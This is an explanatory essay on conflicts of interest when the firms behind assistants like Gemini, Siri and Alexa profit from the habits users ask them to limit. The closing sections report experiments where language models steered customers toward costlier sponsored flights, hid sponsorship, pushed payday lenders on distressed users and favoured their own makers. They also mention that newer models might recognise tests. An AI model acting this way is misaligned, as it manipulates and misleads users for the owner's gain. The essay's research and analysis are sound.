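# Conflicts of interest when an assistant's owner profits from what users ask it to limit

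## What is the conflict of interest, and which assistants have it?

People use AI assistants, and the limiting tools built into phones and apps, to help them watch fewer videos, spend less on games or bet less. The company that runs the assistant or tool often earns money from the same behaviour. For example, someone who asks Gemini to help them watch less YouTube is using a product of Google, which owns YouTube and sells the advertising on it.

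Gemini offers only modest help to someone who wants to limit their use of an app on an Android phone. Google's help page *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* lists the actions Gemini can carry out on the device, including pausing a video, opening an app or a settings menu, and starting a clock timer. The list doesn't include capping an app's daily use. Android has an app timer that does this, but according to Google's instructions, the user has to set it by hand in the phone's settings. Someone who wants to stop after half an hour of YouTube can therefore ask Gemini to start a clock timer, which rings but leaves the app open, or to open the settings.

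Whether it is fair to read this as a company protecting its revenue depends on distinctions that require defining a few terms.

The owner is the firm that runs an assistant or limiting tool and receives the revenue connected with it. A limiting request is a user's request for help doing less of something, such as watching, spending, betting or chatting. A conflict of interest exists when the owner earns more if it serves the user worse, whether or not anyone acts on it.

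Some users who ask an assistant to help them limit something want more than advice. They want a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes it harder or more expensive to break their own plan, such as an app blocker whose password a friend keeps. People want such devices because of present bias, the tendency to give the present more weight than their earlier plan did. Self-exclusion, a term from gambling, is a strong commitment device in which a person asks one operator, or every operator in a scheme, to refuse them service for a fixed period. An app timer that its user can turn off at will is a weak one.

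### Conflict, misconduct and incompetence

A conflict of interest is only an incentive, while misconduct means acting on it. In an assistant, misconduct would mostly take the form of steering, which means using ranking, wording, omission or interruption to move the user towards the option that earns the owner more. Incompetence is a failure unrelated to revenue. All three can look the same to a user who asked for help and got little.

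Gemini's shortcomings on Android could simply reflect incompetence or unfinished work. In *Digital Wellbeing v1.50 beta gives us our first look at Weekly Insights*, Siddiqui (2026) tried an unreleased screen-time recap that sends the user to Gemini, which replied that it had no direct access to usage statistics. An assistant without that data is poorly placed to help someone watch less, whatever its owner wants.

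But Google can build limits that work from a chat window. *Family Link Gets Gemini for Easier Controls* (Tim, 2026) describes a feature that reached US users in December 2026. A parent who uses Family Link, Google's parental-control service, can type "Adjust downtime to 8 p.m." and the child's device changes right away. Google's help page describes no comparable feature for adults who want to restrict themselves. That makes technical difficulty a weaker excuse, but it doesn't establish a motive, because the difference may have other explanations. Google says parents told it they could use more help with their children's screen time, and a supervised account already gives someone else authority over the device.

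A paired test can separate the explanations by comparing the answers to two requests that differ in only one feature, such as whose product the user wants to limit. If Gemini handles a request about Netflix as clumsily as one about YouTube, a general gap is the better explanation. The help page supports that explanation, since it lists no daily cap for any app. But even a general gap involves some conflict of interest, because Google also sells advertising inside other companies' apps.

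A conflict of interest can keep a tool weak even if nobody decides to weaken it. The people who would improve the tool cannot show that the work would bring in revenue, so it may get little funding or priority. This possibility lies somewhere between misconduct and incompetence, and it leaves no decision that anyone could later find and object to.

Owners with a conflict sometimes act against their financial interest. YouTube now lets any user hide Shorts, its feed of short videos, by setting a daily limit of zero minutes. EMARKETER's *YouTube adds an off switch for Shorts, its biggest growth engine* reports that Shorts gets around 200 billion views a day and suggests that the setting may be a response to regulatory pressure after a court defeat. If so, that pressure outweighed YouTube's incentive to keep people watching.

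### Five ways to earn from the behaviour

The best-known source of the conflict is advertising, where income rises roughly with the time people spend. Income also depends on what viewers do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, credits YouTube's advertising growth chiefly to direct-response products, which aim to get viewers to act immediately, in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). An hour of absent-minded viewing may therefore earn less than ten minutes that end in an order, although a person who closes the app sees no advertisements.

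Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns money the same way and plans to combine its assistant with the feed. It told investors that people would soon open its apps to find "an AI that understands you" and can choose or generate content for them. Users who wanted help scrolling less would then be asking the same system that supplies their feed.

App stores make money from users' purchases by taking a commission. According to Apple's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), when Apple sells another company's app, it counts only its commission as revenue. If a player asks Siri, Apple's assistant, for help spending $50 a month less in a game, Apple loses its percentage of that $50 and the game's developer loses the rest. Google also earns money from apps and in-app purchases through its store, Google Play.

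When a user buys less, an owner that sells its own content or goods loses all the revenue from the missed sale, though it also saves the cost of supplying the item. Amazon lists its voice assistant, Alexa, alongside its websites and mobile apps as a way for customers to reach its shops, so someone who asks Alexa for help buying less is asking through one of Amazon's sales channels.

Subscriptions create a slower conflict. A subscriber who watches two hours a month pays the same as one who watches fifty, so the owner loses no revenue when a limit takes effect. The owner could lose revenue later if the subscriber notices how little they watch and cancels. Until then, less viewing may not save the owner much. Alphabet, for example, pays the firms that license content to it, mainly for YouTube, according to revenue, subscriber numbers or a flat fee.

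The last route is payment for the assistant itself, which matters when a user wants to chat with it less. The owner's incentive depends on how it charges. An owner that charges by the amount of use loses money when use falls. One that charges a flat monthly fee may save money when use falls, provided the customer does not cancel, because it pays for the computing power each answer uses. Google One, a flat-fee subscription, includes access to Google's most capable Gemini models. If the assistant carries advertising, as ChatGPT does, the owner's revenue again depends on how long people use it. *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google is developing a daily cap on Gemini use, but for children's supervised accounts, where parents can currently only allow the assistant or block it.

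### Owners, requests and the money involved

The table below pairs owners with requests to limit something they profit from. Its figures cover calendar 2025, except Apple's, which cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. YouTube's combined total comes from Google's chief executive, Pichai, in *Q4 earnings call*, Meta's figure from Meta (2026), and Netflix's from MediaPost's *YouTube Revenue Topped $60B In 2025, Ad Spend Rose 9%*. Apple's full-year figure for Services, the division that includes the App Store, comes from Shubham's (2026) *Apple Services reaches new all-time revenue high*. It is consistent with the $91.7 billion that Apple (2026) reported for the first nine months.

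| Owner and tool | Limiting request | Main route | Revenue the request threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | Watch less YouTube | Advertising, subscriptions | Alphabet reports $40.4 billion from YouTube advertising; Pichai puts the total with subscriptions above $60 billion |
| Meta, Meta AI | Scroll Instagram less | Advertising | Instagram's share of the $201.0 billion that Meta took in |
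| Apple, Siri | Spend less inside games | Commission | The App Store's share of Services, which Shubham puts at $123.3 billion |
| Amazon, Alexa | Buy less on Amazon | Own goods, commission | $269.3 billion from its online stores and $172.2 billion from services to outside sellers |
| Netflix, its own app | Stop after one episode | Subscriptions | $45.2 billion according to MediaPost, at risk only if viewers cancel |
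| Google, Gemini | Chat with Gemini less | Fees for the assistant | Google One's share of the $48.0 billion that Alphabet earned from subscriptions, platforms and devices |
| Apple, Siri | Watch less YouTube | Almost none | At most a commission on YouTube subscriptions bought through the App Store |

These sums are upper limits on what an owner could lose. The actual loss would be the revenue lost per user multiplied by the number of users who would keep to a limit. Revenue is also a poor guide to profit. In those nine months Apple's Services cost $21.8 billion to provide, which left about 76 cents of each dollar of revenue before overheads. Amazon's North American business kept about 7 cents of each dollar in 2025 after all its operating expenses. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that a dollar a user doesn't spend in a game probably costs Apple more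 than a dollar not spent on household goods costs Amazon.

The conflict is also stronger at some firms than at others. YouTube's advertising made up about a tenth of Alphabet's revenue in 2025. Services made up about a quarter of the $479 billion that Apple (2026) reported for its fiscal year. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes Meta as a company that makes its money through advertising, so a request to scroll less affects its main business. A diversified company can more easily afford an honest limiting tool. But that helps only a little if the decision falls to managers whose own results depend on viewing time, and Alphabet reports Gemini and YouTube in the same business segment.

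Siri appears twice in the table because the conflict depends on both the assistant's owner and the user's request. Apple stands to lose money when a user spends less on games, but almost none when the same user watches less YouTube. It might even gain, since it runs its own video service. An owner in that position has the opposite temptation, to be a little too keen on limiting the use of a rival's service.

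### Where a limit can lose its force

A limit can weaken at several points between the user's wish and any change in behaviour, and the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to cap their use of an app. Sixty learn that a cap exists, half of those finish setting it, and a third of those still keep to it a month later. Only ten people end up using the app less, though no single step looks scandalous. An owner that would rather keep the revenue can neglect one or two of these steps without sabotaging anything.

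1. Whether the owner offers the limit, and in what range. A limit can exist and still exclude the setting a user wants. When YouTube introduced its cap on Shorts in October 2025, the lowest choice was 15 minutes a day, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Lets Users Remove Shorts From Its Home Feed Via Timer Setting*. Parents got the option of zero in January 2026, and other users got it later.

2. The default. A limit that starts switched on reaches people who never open a settings menu. On Android even the chart of one's own phone use waits for a new user to tap "Show data", as Google's *Set timers for your apps* explains. The choice of assistant has a default too. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan points out that a button or wake word selects an assistant before the user can compare it with any other. An Android user who wants advice from a firm with no stake in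 YouTube may have to go looking for it.

3. The steps needed to set it. Google's guide to the app timer runs to eight steps. That overstates the labour a little, since the first two consist of swiping up and opening the settings, but a parent with Family Link can change a child's limit in one sentence.

4. How easily the user can override it. Gemini will add minutes to a running clock timer on request, so extending the limit takes no more effort than setting it. A child whose phone locks at eight has to ask a parent for bonus time, and the parent may refuse. Adults who limit themselves usually hold their own keys, which is why commitment devices so often involve a delay or another person.

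5. The assistant's reply when the user wavers. Someone who set a limit in the morning asks at eleven at night for twenty more minutes. The assistant can agree, repeat the user's own reasons back to them, propose a short wait, or recommend something to watch, which is easy for Gemini because it connects with YouTube. Srinivasan warns that assistants' answers can "privilege first-party properties", meaning the owner's own products. Tone matters as well: Android Authority's *Digital Wellbeing could soon give you a weekly reality check* (2026) reproduced draft instructions in which Google tells its model to avoid quoting numbers and to stay "encouraging and calm" about phone use. That could be tact, or it could blunt the message, and the wording alone does not settle which.

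6. What the owner measures afterwards. Take-up, the share of users offered a tool who switch it on, is easy to count and can look healthy while viewing stays where it was. Minutes in the app come closer to what the user wanted. They still mislead if the viewing moves elsewhere: the zero setting for Shorts works only on phones and tablets, according to EMARKETER, so a drop there could hide a rise on the television. Only a total across devices would show whether the person watched less, and the owner is usually the one party with the data to calculate it.

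## When does a firm gain from a limit that works?

An owner that helps people watch, spend or chat less gives up some revenue immediately. It may earn that revenue back if users who feel in control stay longer. That depends on how the owner charges and on whether users can tell if a limit works.

### Present bias and naive users

Economists often describe present bias with a formula called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, writes the value that a person sees, at time t, in the present and everything after it as:

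U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + …]

Each u is the pleasure or displeasure that arrives in one period. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which is close enough to 1 over a few days to ignore. The factor β represents present bias by shrinking everything after the present by the same proportion. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias, while someone with a β of 0.8 gives anything in the future only 80% of its weight.

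Suppose an extra hour of videos tonight brings 10 units of pleasure and causes 12 units of tiredness tomorrow. This morning both are in the future, so someone with a β of 0.8 counts the pleasure as 8 and the tiredness as 9.6, and plans an early night. At 11 p.m. the pleasure is immediate and counts as 10, but the tiredness still counts as 9.6, so they watch.

A sophisticated user foresees this change of mind and would welcome a lock on the app at eleven. A naive user, who underestimates their present bias, expects to keep to the plan and sees no need for a lock. Many people are partly aware of their bias, but they may not bother with a lock either. For example, someone who believes their β is 0.9 expects to weigh 10 against 10.8 tonight and go to bed.

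Laibson interprets most of the field evidence as showing substantial naivety. In an experiment by Fedyk, participants had an average β of 0.82. They put other participants' β at 0.87, which is nearly right, but their own at 1.03, which implies no present bias. Few firms sell a pure commitment device, which also hints at naivety. Laibson's short list of such devices includes website blockers and an alarm clock that jumps off the nightstand.

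### The *Digital Addiction* experiment

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured self-control problems in phone use. They recruited American adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that logged their screen time during the spring and summer of 2020. The results cover 1,933 people's use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these apps.

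A random quarter of the participants entered the bonus arm. For three weeks they could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut their use below a benchmark close to their earlier average, up to a total of $150. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39% compared with the control group. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

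A separate draw assigned 60% of participants to the limit arm, where they could set a daily limit for each app. Any change took effect the next day. When time ran out, some participants could extend the limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 89% at some point set one tight enough to bind, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the limit arm used the six apps 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a cut of 16%. Participants spent about 12 of those minutes on other apps on the same phone, so an owner with several popular apps might regain in some of them part of the time it loses in another.

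The estimate for which the study is best known, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, is almost twice the cut that the limits achieved. It comes from a model that treats temptation as an extra pull, measured in dollars per hour, which people feel in the moment but leave out of their plans. In simplified form, Allcott and colleagues reach it as follows:

1. The bonus shows how use responds to price. A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so each dollar per hour removes about 22 minutes.
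2. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If they removed all temptation, its pull must have been worth about $1.09 an hour.
3. The slow fade after the bonus shows the strength of habit. An extra minute a day in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. Over all later periods this comes to about 0.49 minutes.
4. Without temptation, people would at first use the apps 24.3 minutes a day less. That would weaken the habit and remove 0.49 times as much again, which would weaken it further. The series 24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) adds up to about 48 minutes, or 31% of 153.

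The 16% is a measurement, and the 31% is a projection that allows for habit. The data don't fully support the projection. If habit worked as it does in the model, the limits should have become more effective over time, but the effect fell to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that motivation may have faded. But the 31% may be too low, because participants often extended their limits, which probably left some temptation in place.

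The experiment found less naivety than Fedyk did. The control group repeatedly underestimated its future use, but only by about 6 minutes a day, and the model implies that people failed to foresee about a quarter of their own temptation. That leaves plenty of demand for limits, but it may not appear without prompting. Only 5% of the sample already used an app to limit their phone use, and the high take-up came after surveys had walked participants through setting limits that matched their own stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues expect that just offering the feature would have had less effect.

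*Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief notes that these figures may have changed because short videos have spread widely since 2020. Most built-in tools, including Apple's and Google's, still let users override a limit immediately. The brief discusses remedies that include rules requiring firms to prompt users to set limits, or to switch on default limits that users could turn off.

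### How much longer must users stay?

A simple break-even rule illustrates what an owner would need in return for a working limit. The rule doesn't come from any of these studies.

Suppose the owner earns the same amount from every minute of use. Its total revenue from a user is then revenue per minute × minutes per month × months before the user leaves. If a limit cuts monthly minutes by a share s, the user must stay at least 1/(1 − s) times as long for the owner to break even.

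A 20% cut therefore requires users to stay 25% longer. If 5% of users leave each month, the average stay is 20 months. It would have to rise to 25, so only 4% could leave each month. The 16% cut in *Digital Addiction* would require a stay 19% longer, and a 31% cut about 45% longer. The rule slightly understates the increase needed, because money that arrives later is worth less. But if the lost minutes were worth little to advertisers, the rule overstates the increase, since s should measure lost revenue.

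Acland and Chow (2018), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, offered players of an online game optional limits, which about a quarter used. The offer shortened sessions by 2.8% and made them 6.1% less frequent, but players kept playing for 5.5% more weeks. Multiplying the averages gives a cut of about 8.7% in weekly play, so players would have had to stay 9.6% longer to keep total play unchanged. An owner earning by the minute would have lost nearly 4% of its revenue, while one charging a flat weekly fee would have gained 5.5%.

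Gambling research also links limits to customers staying longer, but the evidence is weaker. *An empirical study of the effect of voluntary limit-setting on gamblers’ loyalty* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2021) used records from an online operator. At every level of play, customers who had set voluntary limits were more likely to be active later. But customers chose whether to set limits, and those who meant to stay may have been more likely to set them.

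#### Flat subscriptions

Under a flat subscription, the owner's revenue doesn't depend on how much people use the product, so the owner gains from any limit that makes them subscribe for longer. Nevskaya and Albuquerque studied this in World of Warcraft, an online game that then cost about 50 cents a day, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Using ‘World of Warcraft’ to cut gamer screen time, increase maker revenue* (2019). They fitted a model to data from 402 players and nearly 15,000 sessions. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Online World Less Addictive*, they describe using it to simulate a limit of two hours a day. The simulated players had shorter sessions but kept their subscriptions for longer.

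They also simulated notices suggesting a break. These increased total playing time for a large group of players, according to Washington University in St. Louis, perhaps because interrupted players are unsatisfied and soon return. But the notices also lengthened subscriptions, INSEAD Knowledge reports, so an owner charging a flat fee could profit whether the tool helps or backfires. The flat fee removes a reason to weaken the tool but gives the owner no reason to check that it works.

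An owner who charges a flat fee can also profit when customers hardly use the product. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Overestimating Self-Control*, followed 7,978 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.8 times a month on average and paid over $17 a visit, although they could have paid $10. A video service can't count on customers like these. Gym members keep paying partly because they expect to go more often, while someone who has decided to watch less has a good reason to cancel.

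#### Commissions from heavy spenders

Where revenue comes from purchases, the owner learns little from looking at the average user. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five players in a hundred provide 80% of an app store's commission on a game. If a limit halves the spending of the other 95, the store loses 10% of that commission. If it halves the spending of the five, the store loses 40%, and those five would have to remain customers twice as long to make up for it. A store could sincerely promote limits to nearly everyone and still have a strong reason to keep them away from its few biggest spenders.

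*The impact of “use in moderation” corporate social marketing (CSM) campaigns* (Bashirzadeh, Howard-Malek and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials of messages that encouraged moderate play in a free-to-play mobile game. In an 11-day trial, messages sent regardless of how much people were playing reduced excessive play and raised purchases. In a yearlong trial, the game showed the message when people were playing too much. The message reduced excessive play and raised retention and purchases, but only among people who had just played to excess for the first time.

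In an earlier abstract, Bashirzadeh, Malek and colleagues (2024) reported that among players who repeatedly played excessively, the message didn't reduce excessive play and made business results worse. This is only indirect evidence about heavy spenders, because people who play a lot don't necessarily spend a lot. Still, a company that acted on these results would stop showing the message to the people with the most persistent problem. The company would lose little, and the message wasn't helping those people anyway, but the results would give it no commercial reason to develop something stronger.

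#### Charging for the limit

An owner could also sell the limit itself. Participants in *Digital Addiction* were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access, or about 20 cents a day, to a tool that cut their use by 22 minutes a day. At that price, an owner that earned less than about 55 cents from an hour of use would make more by selling the limit than by withholding it. In practice the owner would collect less, because about 42% of participants wouldn't give up any money and a single price can't match what each person would pay. People might also resent paying a company to limit their use of its own product.

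### What naive customers do to competition

Under the break-even rule, the owner's reward for a good limit is the length of a customer's stay. Theories of firms with naive customers explain why that reward may be small. In *Contract Design and Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier derive the most profitable contract for a firm to offer customers who partly misjudge their future behaviour. For goods with immediate benefits and delayed harms, the firm sets the price of each use above what it costs to provide. It also makes leaving difficult and puts fees late in the contract, since customers underestimate how much they will use and how likely they are to renew. The predictions fit contracts in the credit card and gambling industries.

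Competition doesn't necessarily correct this. In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, Heidhues and Kőszegi model lenders who compete for borrowers with a taste for immediate gratification. The lenders offer cheap basic terms with heavy penalties for delay. In their model, most borrowers who misjudge themselves borrow too much, pay the penalties and end up much worse off. Laibson similarly finds that competition can drive employers' profits to zero while naive workers still do worse than if they had turned down the job.

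The same reasoning should apply to limiting tools. A player who expects to spend $5 a month in a game sees little value in a $10 cap. If one game has a firm cap and charges an entry fee to cover the lost sales, while another is free but has a weak cap, the free game looks better to that player. The company with the firm cap loses customers to a rival that may not be making much money.

An owner can also get this wrong with good intentions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants only to make its users happy but sees only what they do. Each user has a deliberate side, which decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive side, which sometimes moves on to the next item regardless. Let q be the chance, after each item, that the deliberate side still wants more, and p the chance that the impulsive side takes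 over. If an average item is worth v and the user's time is worth W elsewhere, then:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

When q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, a user with no impulsive side looks at 10 items and gains 5 units of benefit. If the platform's content becomes harder to put down and p rises to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items and the benefit falls to 1. Once p passes about 0.83, the benefit turns negative and the user stops opening the app, so the platform sees engagement rise by 40% or more and then loses the user without warning.

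A good limit would take this user from 14 items back towards 10. Engineers who judged features by session length would record a drop of almost 30% and might well remove the limit, even if they never considered advertising. They would see its value only if they followed users long enough to notice that fewer of them quit. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the user's deliberate side correctly anticipates the impulsive one. Naive users would presumably take longer to leave, so even a patient owner would see the limit's benefit later and less clearly.

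A firm may learn more by asking users than by watching them. Northwestern University's *Customer ratings could help identify gamers who have lost control* (2025) describes research suggesting that an inverted pattern in customer ratings may signal problematic use. The owner would still have to want to identify that use.

### Why a weak tool escapes blame

Someone who sets a 30-minute cap and taps past it at night remembers doing so, but is unlikely to think about the designers who made one tap enough. They also can't know what they would have done if the app had made them wait two minutes. The obvious conclusion for them is that they lack willpower. A naive user, who always expects next week to be easier, may not even conclude that, and so has no reason to look for a better tool.

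A limit's popularity is also weak evidence of its quality. In *When Commitment Fails*, John presents evidence that people frequently choose commitment contracts that don't suit them because they misjudge their own present bias. Ek and Samahita (2023) found that some people wanted too much commitment, but more wanted too little, and the second group lost more in total. An owner can therefore truthfully say that people prefer its looser limits, even if a stricter one would have served them better.

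Finding out whether a limit works requires comparing similar people with and without it. Allcott and colleagues needed a custom app and nearly 2,000 participants to detect a difference of 22 minutes a day. A single user can't run such a comparison, but an owner can do it easily, as TikTok did with its time limit.

### When reputation disciplines the owner

Some firms profit from restraining people who never asked for it. Laibson points to employers and universities, which impose deadlines, attendance rules and progress reviews but seldom advertise them. Naive people wouldn't choose a university for its deadlines. Laibson argues that they don't try to predict their own behaviour in such complicated settings, and instead go by ratings, reputation and their own memories. If students at a strict university do better, it will attract applicants and so benefit from its strictness without advertising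 it.

For reputation to work with a limiting tool, users would need to see how much they used the product over months and on every device, credit or blame the tool for the result, and tell people who are still choosing. Few of these conditions hold today. Nobody publishes figures comparing how much less people watch after asking different assistants for help. Many people rate an app on how pleasant it is to use, and a firm limit is unpleasant when it works. Clients of financial advisers paid by commission have a similar problem, because they can't easily tell bad advice from a bad market. Laibson doesn't expect reputation to work everywhere. Exploitative contracts remain common in credit cards, gambling and mobile phones, and an employer's deadlines don't govern what people do at home.

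Users must also be able to leave, but the limiting tool is a small part of what a platform offers them. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. Few people would give up that much because its limiting tool worked poorly. A small number of networks also hold most of the audience, so each has less reason to compete on features that benefit users.

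Reputation and competition are more likely to reward a firm for a limit that works when one person chooses the limit for another. Fedyk's participants estimated other people's present bias almost correctly but did not recognize their own, so a parent is likely to see that a child needs a firm limit and to notice when it fails. This may partly explain why Google has made it easier to set limits for a child than for oneself.

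## Do AI assistants favour their owners over their users?

An owner's interests can influence an assistant's answers through instructions, such as a line asking it to promote a sponsor, or through training, which may leave a model partial to its maker even if nobody intended that. Researchers have tested both. The tests with instructions produced more dramatic results, but they are weaker evidence about the products people use today.

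### Assistants with a sponsor to please

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 language models the role of booking assistant on a travel website. The system prompt, which holds a business's standing instructions to a model, mentioned that certain airlines sponsored the site and nudged the model towards them without ordering it to recommend them. The customer could choose between two flights on similar schedules. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment in *Just Ask for a Table*, and give the prices as $1,200 to $1,500 for the sponsored flight and $500 to $700 for the other.

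The travel site profits here, and it would be the assistant's owner even if it rented the model from a company such as OpenAI. Wu and colleagues varied the customer's job and circumstances to suggest wealth or poverty, and ran many of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They ran 100 trials of each combination. All 23 models date from 2025 or earlier.

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a large majority of the models favoured the sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, recommended it 83% of the time. Across all models, the rate was 64.1% for customers who seemed rich and 48.6% for those who seemed poor. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended it to customers who seemed poor less than 30% of the time.

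The more expensive flight offered rich customers nothing in return for the extra $700, although one could defend the gap on the grounds that the extra cost hurts them less. Reasoning widened the gap. It raised the rate for rich customers by 17.5 percentage points and lowered it for poor customers by 9, but the second change was within the margin of error.

To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the site's commission and the customer's wealth, then fitted this formula:

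Log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is a model's basic leaning towards the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to the extra cost for the customer, and γ is its sensitivity to what the site earns. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but their response to the commission was less consistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ only 0.01. The mention of a sponsor swayed most models, but the size of the commission often made little difference. Wu and colleagues caution that a model which already recommends the sponsor nearly every time has little room to recommend it more when the commission rises.

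The table lists the seven behaviours the experiments measured. The rates for praise, hidden prices and hidden sponsorship count only conversations in which the assistant brought up the sponsored flight.

| Behaviour | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a dearer sponsored option | Customer asks which of two flights to take | Grok 4.1 Fast 83% |
| Raising a sponsored option unasked | Customer asks to book a particular unsponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 up to 94% |
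| Praising it above the customer's choice | Same | Grok 4.1 Fast about 95%, Claude Opus 4.5 at most 4% |
| Hiding its price | Same | 21% on average |
| Hiding the sponsorship | Same | 65% on average |
| Promoting a service the user doesn't need | Student asks for help with a maths problem the model can solve | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Gemini 3 Pro 39%, Claude Opus 4.5 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| Promoting a harmful service | User in financial trouble asks for advice, and the sponsors are payday lenders | Claude Opus 4.5 at most 1%, every other model tested at least 60% |

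The assistants misled customers by leaving out information, which is harder for a user to catch than a lie. They told no detectable lies about prices, flight times or stopovers.

The payday-loan result is the most troubling, because the system prompt called for promotion only when it was "necessary for the user's benefit". A model could have followed that instruction fully without mentioning a lender, and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never mentioned one.

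Even a well-meaning owner can't rely on instructing a model to put customers first. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most served the customer better, but many complied only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini served the customer worse, and often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

### Newer models and a simple defence

Maier and colleagues ran the same tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average and the OpenAI models 53%. The highest rate, 81%, came from Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba released in February 2026, so at least one 2026 model still behaves this way. But most of the ten open-weight models are small, and the tests included none of the leading commercial models of 2026.

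Payday lenders came up in 96% of the open-weight models' replies to a user in financial distress, and in all 200 replies from the OpenAI models. Maier and colleagues counted these mentions by keyword search, so a reply that warned against such a loan would count as promotion. They checked a small sample of 30 replies by hand and judged the problem minor.

They also found that the rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI ones when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. A person who wants to watch less could try asking for a table of every available limit, including those made by other companies. This might work less well, since the model was already given both flights, while an assistant asked about limits has to generate the options itself.

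The replication also shows how easily a technical fault can distort such numbers. In one early run the sponsored rate was 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%. The gap arose because the AI model grading the answers had reached its word limit before giving a verdict, and the software recorded the blanks as "unclear".

### From an instruction to a product

These experiments show what a model would do if its owner asked it to favour the owner's interests, but they aren't evidence that any owner has done so. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviews the advertising that companies have put into their assistants and finds mostly labelled ads separate from the answer. It identifies no publicly documented product that auctions places inside the generated text.

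That is only partly reassuring, because users rarely see an assistant's system prompt, and an owner could use it to favour its own services without holding an auction. Wu and colleagues also tested only prompts, so their results don't show what an owner could achieve by rewarding a model during training for answers that bring in money.

The maths test is probably the closest of the seven to a user asking for a limit. Every model solved the student's problem, and many then promoted a sponsor. An assistant with a similar instruction might set a user's 30-minute cap correctly and then suggest something to watch. Anyone who checked only whether it had set the cap would find no fault.

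### Partiality without an instruction

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for loyalty in models that had no instruction to favour anyone. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 news stories that each reflected badly on one of those companies. They used 25 kinds of question, such as whether the story was accurate or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other AI models scored how favourable each reply was.

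Some models are more favourable than others about everything, and some scandals are worse than others, so the analysis removed the average effect of each model, story, question and judge. It then measured how much more favourable a company's models were about their own maker than these averages would predict. A score of 1 would mean complete favour towards the maker and complete disfavour towards everyone else, 0 would mean no partiality, and a negative score would mean harshness towards the maker.

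| Company | Partiality |
|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be chance, while the last three are indistinguishable from zero. The models that showed no partiality include those from Google and Meta, the companies that earn the most from people's viewing and scrolling. A company can evidently have a conflict of interest without its model favouring it.

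Finke and Casper can't tell why some models favour their makers. A company might have trained for it, or the bias might have come from training text written by employees. A model might also have developed the goal of protecting its maker without anyone intending it. At the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest models were the least partial, which could be progress, coincidence, or a sign that newer models recognize when they are being tested.

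In one of the paired tests in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. The company named shouldn't affect the answer, but Claude models gave a lower probability when it was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

In a second test, closer to everyday advice, the user has an interesting job and an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asks for research on how much an interesting job matters. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. A user who read only one such answer would see a plausible summary of real papers and have no reason to suspect bias.

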